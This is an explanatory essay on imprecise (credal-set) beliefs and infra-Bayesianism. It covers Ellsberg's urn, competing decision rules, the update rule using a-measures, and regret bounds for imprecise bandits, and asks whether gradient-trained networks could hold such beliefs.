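# Can gradient-trained learning systems have imprecise, infra-Bayesian beliefs?

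## What is an imprecise belief?

An imprecise belief is a state of uncertainty described by a set of probability distributions, whereas standard Bayesian theory uses a single distribution. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have worked with such beliefs for decades, mostly to model agents who have too little evidence to determine exact probabilities. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent with imprecise beliefs should learn and act. Nobody has yet settled whether a neural network could acquire such beliefs through ordinary training.

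On the standard picture, an agent divides the ways the world might be into states and gives each state a number from 0 to 1, so that the numbers add up to 1. The numbers form a probability distribution, and a belief that one distribution captures is a precise belief. A distribution also fixes what a bet is worth. The agent multiplies the payoff in each state by the probability of that state, adds the results to get the expected payoff, and takes the option for which this is highest. (Payoffs here count whatever the agent values, so any dislike of risk is already in them.)

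Imprecise probability theory applies these same methods to every distribution in a set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion and the whole committee represents one agent's belief. A set that is closed and convex is called a credal set. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, and convex means that it includes every weighted average of any two distributions in it.

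Requiring a credal set to be convex can add distributions that link X and Y, even when every original member treats them as independent. Suppose one committee member gives X and Y a probability of 1/3 each, another gives them 2/3 each, and both treat them as independent. The even mixture of the two gives X and Y a probability of 1/2 each, so independence would require "both X and Y" to have probability 1/4, but the mixture gives it 5/18.

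For a bet $f$, every distribution $p$ in a credal set $C$ yields an expected payoff. The smallest of these is the lower expectation:

$$\underline{E}(f)=\min_{p\in C}\sum_{\omega}p(\omega)f(\omega).$$

The upper expectation is the largest expected payoff among the members of $C$. If $C$ has only one member, the upper and lower expectations are equal and the agent has a precise belief. Adding mixtures of members to $C$ changes neither expectation, because a mixture's expected payoff always lies between those of the members it combines.

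An agent with a credal set still needs a decision rule, because the distributions in the set may rank its options differently. Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the option whose lower expectation is highest. Two main rivals are more permissive. E-admissibility allows any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Maximality excludes an option only when some single alternative has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set.

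Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares the rules on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. One of six options pays 2.35 however the coin lands. Another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, for a lower expectation of 2.28, and a third pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, for a lower expectation of 1.2. A maximin chooser takes the sure 2.35 because it has the highest lower expectation of the six. The bet on tails has a higher expectation than 2.35 whenever the chance of heads is below 0.4125, and the 3-or-2 bet does whenever it is above 0.35, so the sure payment is never the best option and is not E-admissible. It is still maximal, because no single option is better across the whole range.

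A maximin chooser can therefore make a choice that no precise believer would make. This holds only if the payoffs measure what the agent values. If the payoffs were sums of money, a person with a precise belief might take the sure 2.35 to avoid risk.

### Ellsberg's urn

A case with only two prizes removes that loophole. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes situations in which many reasonable people make choices that no assignment of probabilities fits, even roughly. In the best known, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and every bet pays 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses.

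The chance of red is 1/3. The chance of black, $b$, could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of yellow is $2/3-b$. The credal set contains every distribution of this form.

| Bet wins on | Expected payoff | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | $b$ | 0 | 2/3 |
| red or yellow | $1-b$ | 1/3 | 1 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People often prefer betting on red to betting on black, and betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. The maximin rule gives this pattern because the worst-case probability of winning is higher for red than for black (1/3 versus 0), and higher for black or yellow than for red or yellow (2/3 versus 1/3).

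No single probability distribution fits both preferences. Let $r$, $b$ and $y$ be the probabilities of the three colours. Preferring red to black requires $r > b$. Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow requires $b + y > r + y$, which simplifies to $b > r$. Risk aversion cannot explain the preferences, because with only two prizes every expected-utility maximiser prefers the better chance of winning.

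The credal set avoids the contradiction because the worst distribution depends on the bet. For a bet on black, the worst case is an urn with no black balls, and for a bet on red or yellow, it is an urn with no yellow balls. The lower expectations also don't add up as probabilities do. A bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a lower expectation of 0, but a bet on black or yellow has a lower expectation of 2/3.

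Whether an imprecise belief leads to the common pattern depends partly on the decision rule. E-admissibility and maximality permit the pattern without requiring it, since black is a better bet than red for some values of $b$ and a worse one for others. If the prize on black rises from 1 to 1.01, maximality still excludes neither bet, whereas an agent who had been exactly indifferent would now switch to black. A maximin agent does not show this insensitivity, because it ranks every pair of bets. Ellsberg proposed a milder rule than maximin, in which people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply.

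Researchers dispute how much the pattern reveals about belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many experimental subjects show it robustly, though some later experiments found it rarer than the literature had assumed. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain it without imprecision, as the habit of someone who suspects a rigged game. A bettor who thinks the other side can adjust the urn will expect few black balls after betting on black and few yellow ones after betting on red or yellow. Each of those beliefs is precise, so the argument from the urn works only if the outcome does not depend on the choice. Troffaes states this assumption outright for his own examples.

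### Beliefs that only look imprecise

A credal set is easy to confuse with a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. Suppose someone thinks each of the 61 possible mixes of black and yellow is equally likely. The average chance of black is then 1/3, so bets on red and black are worth exactly the same. Other weights can give a different average, but each set of weights gives only one. To produce the common pattern of choices, that average would have to be below 1/3 for the first choice and above 1/3 for the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that one could use the weights for something other than averaging. That might rationalise the pattern but would depart from orthodox theory as much as a credal set does.

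Machine-learning researchers use both second-order distributions and credal sets. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, describes second-order distributions as the most prominent way to represent what a model does not know. In a Bayesian model, the distribution is over the model's parameters. In evidential deep learning, the network outputs a second-order distribution directly, in a single pass. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) presents credal sets as the alternative. A credal predictor returns a set of distributions over the possible labels for each input. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) specifies such a set by giving each label a lower and an upper probability. A claim that a network "represents uncertainty about its own probabilities" may therefore refer to either a second-order distribution or a credal set,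 and second-order distributions, the more common of the two, average to a precise belief.

A vague report of a precise belief is different from an imprecise belief. A person may have a degree of belief of exactly 40% but, having little confidence in the figure, say "35 to 45". The philosopher Isaac Levi insisted on distinguishing such a report from a belief that is itself indeterminate. Katie Steele has pointed out that people's choices in Ellsberg's urn problem distinguish the two. If a person had a precise belief within the reported range, a single distribution in that range would explain all their choices, but no single distribution explains the common pattern. Similarly, a range of readings from a network may come from a coarse instrument even if the network's belief is precise.

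A high-entropy forecast is precise too. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the outcomes, so for a coin it is highest when heads and tails each get 0.5. A precise believer may well give heads 0.5 both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin of wholly unknown bias. With credal sets, the fair coin gets the single value 0.5 and the unknown coin gets the whole interval from 0 to 1.

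Precise beliefs can still reflect this difference in how they respond to evidence. After three heads in a row, someone who started by treating every bias as equally likely raises their probability of heads on the next toss from 0.5 to 0.8, while someone certain that the coin is fair stays at 0.5. Philosophers call this stability resilience. But before the first toss the two bets have the same expected payoff, so resilience gives someone with precise beliefs no reason to prefer the fair coin.

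### The dispute over precision

The case for imprecise beliefs starts from the idea that evidence often fails to support any exact probability. In Adam Elga's example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you are asked how likely it is that the next item will be toothpaste. Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce have all argued that anyone who gives an exact answer in situations like this claims more than the evidence warrants. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) makes a similar claim for machine learning, that sets encode ignorance more directly, while a distribution adds assumptions beyond separating plausible hypotheses from implausible ones.

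Joyce illustrates the complaint with a coin of unknown bias. Someone who considers every bias equally likely must put the chance of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses at exactly 17/101, which is 1/606 more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. They must therefore hold that betting on the die instead would be a mistake, and Joyce doubts that anyone knows enough about the coin to say so.

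Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that the charge of false exactness also applies to imprecise beliefs. If the right belief about toothpaste is the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, a defender of imprecise beliefs must explain why the upper bound is 0.8 and not 0.80001. The defender could say that several intervals are permissible, but then several exact numbers might be permissible too. Using the full interval from 0 to 1 whenever the chances are unknown would make almost every uncertain belief maximally vague, since people hardly ever know chances. The remaining option is to replace the sharp boundary with a weight for how well each distribution fits the evidence, but Carr argues that such weights are just ordinary degrees of belief about which distribution the evidence supports.

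She therefore proposes that unclear evidence can leave it unclear which precise belief is right. The agent should then have a precise belief about the toothpaste but be uncertain whether it is the rational one. She thinks the case for imprecise beliefs is no stronger if the standards of rationality themselves fail to single out a number. Similarly, if I promise you £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers and you turn up in a borderline pair, it may be indeterminate whether I owe you the money, but it doesn't follow that I owe you an indeterminate amount.

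The forum post *Should you go with your best guess?*, which defends indeterminate beliefs, concedes that the endpoints of an interval are arbitrary but replies that an interval is still less arbitrary than a point. That seems right, but it doesn't show that evidence ever *demands* a set of probabilities. Carr's view, though, has an implication for choice that not everyone will accept. She suggests that agents act on their precise belief and leave their doubts about its rationality out of the calculation. An agent who does this and maximises expected payoff cannot show the Ellsberg pattern. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is over whether that counts against the agent or against the pattern.

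Elga's objection concerns choices made in sequence. Suppose a coin has unknown bias. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B has the same payoffs with heads and tails swapped. Each bet alone has a lower expectation of −10, so a maximin chooser who considers one bet at a time refuses both and misses a certain gain of 5. A maximin chooser who looks ahead accepts both, because adding B to A turns a possible loss of 10 into a sure gain of 5, so accepting A leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0. Carr agrees that maximin escapes this objection, but criticizes it for sometimes requiring an agent to turn down free information.

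Carr's thesis is about what rationality requires, but a trained network could have imprecise beliefs whether or not it ought to. Carr also allows that an imprecise model may describe human psychology better than a precise one. Infra-Bayesianism has a different motive from the one in the toothpaste case, which is that an agent may have to deal with an environment more complex than itself.

### Training a network

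A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as a stretch of text, and computes an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. A loss function assigns each output a penalty, and training searches for weights that keep the penalties low.

Log loss, the usual penalty for forecasts, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened. If the network gave the correct word a probability of 0.8, the loss is about 0.22. At 0.1 it is about 2.3, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

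Gradient descent searches for weights that lower the loss. For each weight, the training program calculates the slope of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose very slightly. These slopes together are the gradient. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, suppose a toy network with one weight $w$ forecasts an event with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. At $w=0$ the forecast is 0.5. If the event happens, the loss is 0.69 and its slope is −0.5, so a step of size 1 raises the weight to 0.5. The forecast rises to 0.62 and the loss on the same event falls to 0.47. Real training repeats this over enormous numbers of examples and weights.

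Developers usually freeze a network's weights after training, but the network still computes new intermediate numbers, called activations, for every input. For example, a network trained on records of draws from thousands of urns stores in its weights what urns tend to have in common. When it receives twenty draws from a new urn, its activations represent what those draws indicate about that urn. Its forecast for the next draw can therefore change with each ball, even though its weights stay the same.

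A network could in principle hold a credal set in its weights, as a lasting feature, or in its activations, computed from the input. Gradient descent adjusts the weights directly and shapes the activations only through them. An ordinary forecasting network outputs a single distribution by construction, so its output could not show a credal set even if the network had one. Any test for a credal set therefore has to use the network's activations or its choices.

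## What does infra-Bayesianism add to a set of distributions?

Infra-Bayesianism is meant for learners whose world is more complex than they are. Any learner starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment. A Bayesian learner also has a prior, which gives each hypothesis a starting weight. It then shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predict well. The learning problem is realizable if the true environment is among the hypotheses and non-realizable if it isn't.

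Realizable problems come with a strong guarantee. As Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, explains, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins shows that if the truth has any positive weight in the prior, however small, the agent's forecasts will eventually match what happens. (The guarantee covers only the course of action the agent actually follows. The agent may stay wrong forever about what other actions would have led to.)

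If the truth has no weight in the prior, the forecasts may never come right. Gelb illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, which a forecaster gets by assuming that a coin has some fixed bias and that every bias is equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the rule gives heads on the next toss a probability of

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

This is where the 0.8 after three heads in a row came from. If the coin has a fixed bias, the forecast converges to it. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, no fixed bias describes it, but the forecast converges to 1/2, the fixed bias that predicts it best.

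Gelb's third coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After the run of 16 heads, the coin has landed heads 21 times in 31 tosses, so the rule gives heads a probability of 22/33, or 2/3. The next 32 tosses are all tails, and the forecast favours heads for the first 11 of them. The 64 tosses after that are all heads, and the forecast favours tails for the first 21. The forecaster also becomes increasingly certain of its wrong estimates. After about a million tosses, its distribution over the coin's bias has a standard deviation of about 0.0005, but the centre still moves between near 2/3 at the end of a run of heads and near 1/3 at the end of a run of tails.

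A Bayesian could fix this particular failure by adding the doubling pattern to the prior, since the pattern is easy to compute. The argument for infra-Bayesianism is that no such addition fixes the general problem. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent. But the world contains the agent, and often other agents at least as complex. Gelb calls this problem irreflexivity. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave a second reason why an agent cannot model itself perfectly. It could read a forecast of its own choice and do the opposite. She described Bayesian agents as having a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple, because they give every other possibility a probability of zero.

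A reader of Gelb's essay questioned whether a learner has to compute a hypothesis to learn it. Suppose a learner wants to know which of two functions someone is applying to diagrams of points and lines. The first gives the size of the largest group of points with a line between every pair, and the second gives the size of the largest group with no lines between them. Nobody knows a fast way to compute either for large diagrams. But a learner who can choose the diagram needs only one example, with a line between every pair of points, because the first function then gives the total number of points and the second gives 1. The reply in the same discussion was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. That is very plausible, but it is a judgement about what people can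 build rather than a theorem.

Some guarantees exist for Bayesians whose prior excludes the truth, but Kosoy said that they require the environment to be ergodic, which roughly means that its long-run frequencies settle. The doubling coin isn't ergodic, because its share of heads keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Kosoy objected that the real world won't settle either until it reaches thermodynamic equilibrium, when nothing interesting will be happening.

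Infra-Bayesianism uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Kosoy's example is an infinite string of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits may follow no computable pattern. The matching hypothesis is the credal set of all distributions that give probability 1 to the even bits being 0, and it is true whatever the odd bits are. Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why a Bayesian couldn't just average over the set. Kosoy answered that the average is a single distribution, so it also assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits, and the agent has no good grounds for those.

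Bad forecasts of the odd bits may do no harm unless somebody exploits those forecasts. An agent could assign probability 1/2 to each odd bit being 1 and still benefit from knowing the even bits.

### A bet against a better predictor

In Gelb's second example, a very good predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions. The answers are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega chooses which question to ask, and the other player can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins 1.1 and an incorrect one loses 1.

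Bob has a precise belief about the answers and about which question Omega will ask. He also assumes that his bet doesn't affect which answer is correct. Whichever question Omega asks, he must give either yes or no a probability of at least 1/2. A bet on that answer has an expected payoff of at least $0.5\times1.1-0.5\times1=0.05$, so Bob takes it.

Omega, however, can predict how Bob would answer both questions. Bob would be right on both with a probability of only 1/4. The rest of the time, Omega asks a question that he will get wrong. His true average payoff is

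$$\tfrac14\times1.1-\tfrac34\times1=-0.475.$$

So Bob expects to gain at least 0.05 a round but loses an average of 0.475. Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a term that usually means a set of bets that is certain to lose. But Bob wins a quarter of the rounds, so his overall loss becomes nearly certain only over many rounds.

Ingrid has a credal set. Every distribution in it treats the answers as Bob does, but the set includes every way Omega's choice of question might depend on the answers. Suppose she plans to bet yes whichever question Omega asks. Under one distribution in the set, Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one. She then wins only when both answers are yes, so her expected payoff is −0.475. Every other pair of bets has a similar worst case. Declining has an expected payoff of 0 under every distribution, so she declines under the maximin rule.

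Bob could reach the same decision with a single distribution if he stopped assuming that his bet was unrelated to the correct answer. He would then resemble the suspicious bettor in Ellsberg's problem, who expects the other side to adjust the urn. Gelb allows this but finds it an odd causal structure to believe in. That structure is accurate in a world with Omega, but Ingrid has the advantage of not needing a model of how Omega chooses.

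The example also works only if neither player can hide a coin toss from Omega. A player who answered by privately tossing a fair coin would be right half the time, whichever question Omega asked, and would gain 0.05 a round. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Appel and Kosoy, 2020) rules this out by treating any source of randomness as part of the environment, where a predictor might be able to read it.

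### Updating each distribution separately

Ingrid's problem involves a single decision. An agent that acts repeatedly must also revise its beliefs as evidence arrives, and the obvious way to revise a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) gives axioms for this method, which economists call full Bayesian updating. An agent that updates this way and chooses by the maximin rule can abandon its own plan.

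*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) demonstrates this with a version of Ellsberg's urn in which the agent learns something before choosing. The argument also works on the urn from the previous section, which has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black for a prize of 1. If it is, the agent gets 1 without betting.

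Before the draw, this is Ellsberg's choice between a bet on "black or yellow" and a bet on "red or yellow". The lower expectation is 2/3 for the first bet and 1/3 for the second, so a maximin agent plans to bet on black.

Now suppose the agent hears that the ball is not yellow. If the chance of black was originally $b$, Bayes' rule gives red a new probability of

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+b}.$$

This ranges from 1, when the urn has no black balls, down to 1/3, when it has no yellow ones. Red now has a lower expectation of 1/3 and black has a lower expectation of 0, so the agent switches to red, even though it had already planned for this observation. Its beliefs lack dynamic consistency, the property that an agent still prefers its original plan after an observation.

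An agent that foresaw the switch would want to avoid the news, so that it could keep the bet worth 2/3 instead of ending up with the one worth 1/3. It would give up anything less than 1/3 of the prize to stay uninformed. Carr criticizes this kind of aversion to free information.

The agent switches because full Bayesian updating, unlike the plan, ignores the chance of winning by drawing a yellow ball. Black looks bad after the news because the urn might contain no black balls. But in that case it contains 60 yellow balls, and the agent would probably have drawn one and won the prize already.

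No update that considers only the remaining outcomes can avoid the problem. If yellow pays nothing, the agent should plan to bet on red, as in Ellsberg's choice between red and black. After hearing "not yellow", the agent faces the same choice whether yellow would have paid 1 or nothing. An agent that looks only at what can still happen must choose the same colour in both cases, so it breaks one of the two plans. Hanany and Klibanoff conclude that no theory can reproduce Ellsberg's pattern here if its agents reason backwards, treating each later decision as if it were the whole problem.

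In economics, consequentialism is the principle of looking only at what can still happen. According to *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity*, a model of people who are not neutral towards ambiguity must relax either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. The paper reports an experiment that tests which principle people violate, and its data reject Bayesian updating for more than half of the participants. Infra-Bayesianism keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism.

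### Keeping the value of what did not happen

To keep the plan intact, the agent has to remember what each distribution implied about the outcomes that the evidence has excluded. Infra-Bayesian beliefs store this information in a-measures. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a compact version of the mathematics for finite problems. An a-measure is a pair $(\lambda\mu,c)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda\geq0$ scales it up or down, and $c\geq0$ is a constant called the offset. The value it gives to a bet $f$ is

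$$\lambda\sum_\omega\mu(\omega)f(\omega)+c.$$

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and the value it gives to a bet is the lowest that any of them gives. A credal set is the special case in which every $\lambda$ is 1 and every $c$ is 0. (The full definition adds some technical conditions, including that a bet paying 0 everywhere has a value of 0 and a bet paying 1 everywhere has a value of 1.)

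Suppose the agent learns that the outcome lies in a set $L$, and let $g(\omega)$ be what it would have received from each outcome outside $L$. The update changes each a-measure in two ways. It deletes the part of the measure that lies outside $L$, and it adds the expected payoff from that part to the offset:

$$(\lambda\mu,c)\;\mapsto\;\Big(\lambda\mu|_L,\;\;c+\lambda\sum_{\omega\notin L}\mu(\omega)g(\omega)\Big).$$

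Here $\mu|_L$ is $\mu$ with the measure of every outcome outside $L$ set to zero. Unlike Bayes' rule, this step does not rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. An a-measure that gave the observation a low probability therefore ends up with a small measure.

In the urn example, each possible chance $b$ of drawing black gives an ordinary distribution, which starts with an offset of 0. When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it keeps the weights of 1/3 on red and $b$ on black. Yellow had a chance of $2/3-b$ and paid 1, so the agent adds $2/3-b$ to the offset.

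| Urn | Measure left on red | Measure left on black | Offset | Value of betting on black | Value of betting on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no black balls ($b=0$) | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| equal black and yellow ($b=1/3$) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| no yellow balls ($b=2/3$) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| lowest value for any $b$ | | | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Black keeps its value of 2/3 and red its value of 1/3, so the agent sticks to its plan. This happens in general because the update only moves expected payoff within each a-measure. Each a-measure's total for any complete plan stays the same, and so does the lowest total. If two plans agree on what to do outside $L$, the agent therefore ranks them the same way before and after the observation.

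A second step rescales the result so that a bet paying 0 on every remaining outcome has value 0 and a bet paying 1 on every remaining outcome has value 1. It subtracts the same number from every bet's value and divides by the same positive number, so it cannot change which bet is best. On this urn, the two values are already 0 and 1, so the second step changes nothing.

If the infradistribution contains only one distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option and the rescaling removes it, so the update reduces to Bayes' rule. An agent with precise beliefs can therefore ignore excluded outcomes without departing from its earlier plans.

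Appel and Kosoy introduce the offset with an example in which the scale $\lambda$ cannot distinguish the hypotheses, because they all make the observation equally likely. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments, to which it cannot assign probabilities. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, if the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

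Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in the first environment and does no harm in the second. Suppose the agent would do that, but the coin lands heads. If the agent updates each environment separately, "heads" earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and "tails" earns the reverse, so the two answers tie with a lowest value of 0. But the tails branch was worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Adding these offsets to half of each reward makes "heads" worth 1 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, and "tails" worth 0.5 and 0.75. The lowest value is now 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent should say "tails", as it would have planned before the toss.

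The right answer also depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed tails. If it would have said "heads", the offsets are 0 and 0.25. The lowest values are then 0.25 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so after seeing heads the agent should say "heads".

Kosoy credits the update rule to Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who published it in 1993 in terms of preferences between options, without a-measures. Each rule in the family they considered specifies the utility the agent would have received in the excluded outcomes. The infra-Bayesian update uses the utilities that the agent actually faced.

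Gilboa and Schmeidler are better known for a maximum-likelihood rule, which keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that this rule also breaks one of the two plans. After "not yellow", it keeps only the urn with no yellow balls, so black is the better bet whatever yellow pays. This matches the plan when yellow pays 1 but reverses it when yellow pays nothing.

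On AXRP, Kosoy said that the main novelty of her work with Appel was connecting imprecise probability to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. She also described a second way to define an infradistribution, as a rule that assigns a value to every bet. Splitting a stake evenly between two bets is worth the average of their values under a precise belief, but can be worth more under an infradistribution. Before any draw from the urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a value of 0, but half a stake on each pays 1/2 on either colour and has a value of 1/3.

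### A prior over imprecise hypotheses

An agent that follows the maximin rule prepares for the worst distribution in its set, so infra-Bayesianism can look like a theory of agents that always expect disaster. For example, Ingrid would decline Omega's bets even if Omega chose its questions at random, and would miss a gain of 0.05 a round.

But an infra-Bayesian agent normally has many hypotheses. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, each is a set of distributions, and the agent has an ordinary prior over the sets. It takes the lower expectation within each hypothesis and then averages the results. If hypothesis $i$ has weight $w_i$ and gives bet $f$ a lower expectation of $\underline{E}_i(f)$, the bet's overall value is

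$$\sum_i w_i\,\underline{E}_i(f).$$

Suppose Ingrid has two hypotheses about Omega. In the first, Omega picks its question at random, and betting is worth 0.05. In the second, Omega might pick in any way, and betting is worth −0.475. If she gives the first a weight of 0.95, the bet is worth $0.95\times0.05-0.05\times0.475\approx0.024$, so she takes it. She declines only if the weight of the first hypothesis is below about 0.905. Her caution now depends on how much weight she gives to the possibility of an adversary, and evidence can change that weight.

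The same agent can also describe its beliefs as one large set. To build it, the agent picks one distribution from each hypothesis, averages them using the prior weights, and repeats this for every possible selection. Aryal and colleagues contrast this weighted mixture with a Knightian mixture, which pools the members of several sets without weights. An agent uses the weighted kind for uncertainty it can express as probabilities and the Knightian kind for the rest, and it can nest either kind inside the other. If every hypothesis contains only one distribution, the weighted mixture is an ordinary Bayesian prior.

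Averaging also stops some frightening hypotheses from paralysing the agent. Suppose that under one hypothesis a meteor may strike at any moment, and the worst case is equally bad whatever the agent does. That hypothesis lowers the value of every option by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice. If a few actions would still be worth taking before the impact, the hypothesis influences the choice only in proportion to its weight and to how much those actions matter.

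Even with a prior over hypotheses, the agent is still pessimistic within each one. If one of Ingrid's sets contains both a helpful and a hostile Omega, she treats that hypothesis as though Omega were hostile. The agent's caution therefore depends on how its designer, or its training, divides the possibilities into sets. This division also affects what the agent can learn and how quickly its regret shrinks.

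### The cost of the update

The infra-Bayesian update depends on the payoffs the agent would have received in the outcomes that were ruled out. A standard Bayesian agent can work out what is probably true before considering what it wants, but the infra-Bayesian update involves both. In the urn example, the best bet after learning that the ball is not yellow depends on what the agent would have received if it had been yellow.

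Hanany and Klibanoff show that this dependence arises with ordinary credal sets as well as with a-measures. They apply Bayes' rule only to the distributions that support the original plan. In their example (with the colours changed to match the urn above), red has a chance of 1/3 and black has a chance between 1/4 and 5/12. They add a third option that pays 19/36 if the ball is either red or black. Before the draw, this option doesn't change the best plan, which is to bet on red if yellow pays nothing and on black if yellow pays 1. After "not yellow", however, the third option is certain to pay 19/36. The agent will still bet on red only if every distribution it keeps gives red a chance of at least 19/36, and on black only if every one gives red a chance of at most 17/36. The two plans therefore require revised credal sets with no distributions in common, so no single revised belief can support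 both.

Payoffs also affect which hypotheses gain weight. Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the observation. An infra-Bayesian agent instead multiplies the weight by the difference between the hypothesis's value when every remaining outcome pays 1 and its value when every remaining outcome pays 0, with the payoffs of excluded outcomes held fixed. This difference equals the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is a single distribution, but it can depend on the payoffs of excluded outcomes if the hypothesis is a larger set.

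For example, suppose an agent gives equal weight to a precise hypothesis, that the urn contains 30 balls of each colour, and an imprecise one, that any mix of black and yellow is possible. The agent then hears "not yellow". The multiplier for the precise hypothesis is 2/3 whatever yellow pays. The multiplier for the imprecise hypothesis is 1/3 if yellow pays nothing, which lowers its weight from 1/2 to 1/3, and 1 if yellow pays 1, which raises its weight from 1/2 to 3/5.

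An agent can avoid the issue by choosing a complete policy at the start, with an action for every sequence of observations, and following it without ever updating. Kosoy noted on AXRP that this works with plain credal sets. The infra-Bayesian update lets an agent reach the same decisions as it goes along, but the agent must still know or estimate the value of the branches that did not happen. Kosoy has since questioned whether a good update rule is necessary and said that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice.

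The update's dependence on payoffs makes imprecise beliefs harder to find in a trained network. If a network followed the infra-Bayesian update, its internal state after "not yellow" might differ between two tasks with the same evidence but different payoffs. A researcher who expected beliefs to depend only on evidence could mistake that difference for noise or for a change in the network's goals.

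## Can imprecise hypotheses be learned from experience?

An agent with several imprecise hypotheses needs a way to find out which are true. Researchers have proved that algorithms can do this in several settings. However, none of these algorithms trains a neural network, and the researchers have not shown that the algorithms run fast enough for large problems.

The proofs concern regret, which is the shortfall of a learner's reward against a stated benchmark. Suppose an agent picks one of several options, known as arms, in each of $N$ rounds. An imprecise hypothesis $H$ assigns each arm $x$ a credal set $H(x)$ of distributions over outcomes. In each round, the environment may draw the outcome from any distribution in that set, and which one it uses may depend on everything that has happened so far. Someone who knew $H$ and nothing else could guarantee an average reward of

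$$v_H=\max_x\min_{p\in H(x)}\mathbb E_p[r]$$

by always playing the arm with the highest lower expectation. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, therefore measures a learner's regret against $H$ as

$$\mathrm{Regret}_H(N)=N\,v_H-\min_{\nu}\,\mathbb E_\nu\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N}r_n\Big],$$

where $\nu$ ranges over every environment that $H$ allows. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, call a class of hypotheses learnable if some algorithm keeps this regret below a constant times $N^p$, with $p<1$, whichever hypothesis is true. The average regret per round then shrinks to zero.

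For example, suppose an agent chooses in each round between two arms, A and B, which give rewards between 0 and 1. Under the first hypothesis, the expected reward in every round is at least 0.6 for arm A and at least 0.3 for arm B. The second hypothesis swaps these bounds. An agent that knows which hypothesis is true can guarantee itself an expected reward of at least 0.6 per round. An agent that doesn't know could play A until its total reward is 200 below 0.6 times the number of rounds played, then switch to B permanently.

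If the first hypothesis is true, the chance that bad luck causes such a shortfall over 10,000 rounds is below 1 in 1,000. If the second is true, the agent loses about 200 in reward before it switches to B, which then guarantees 0.6 a round. Its average regret over the 10,000 rounds is therefore at most about 0.02 a round. The margin only has to grow slightly faster than $\sqrt N$, so the average regret tends to zero. The agent never has to estimate A's expected reward, which may never settle.

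Appel and Kosoy compare the learner with the maximin value, which is a modest benchmark. Theories of learning in hostile environments usually compare the learner with the best fixed action in hindsight, which can earn much more. Appel and Kosoy avoid that comparison because an earlier theorem shows that, in some decision problems with many steps, regret against the best fixed action must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

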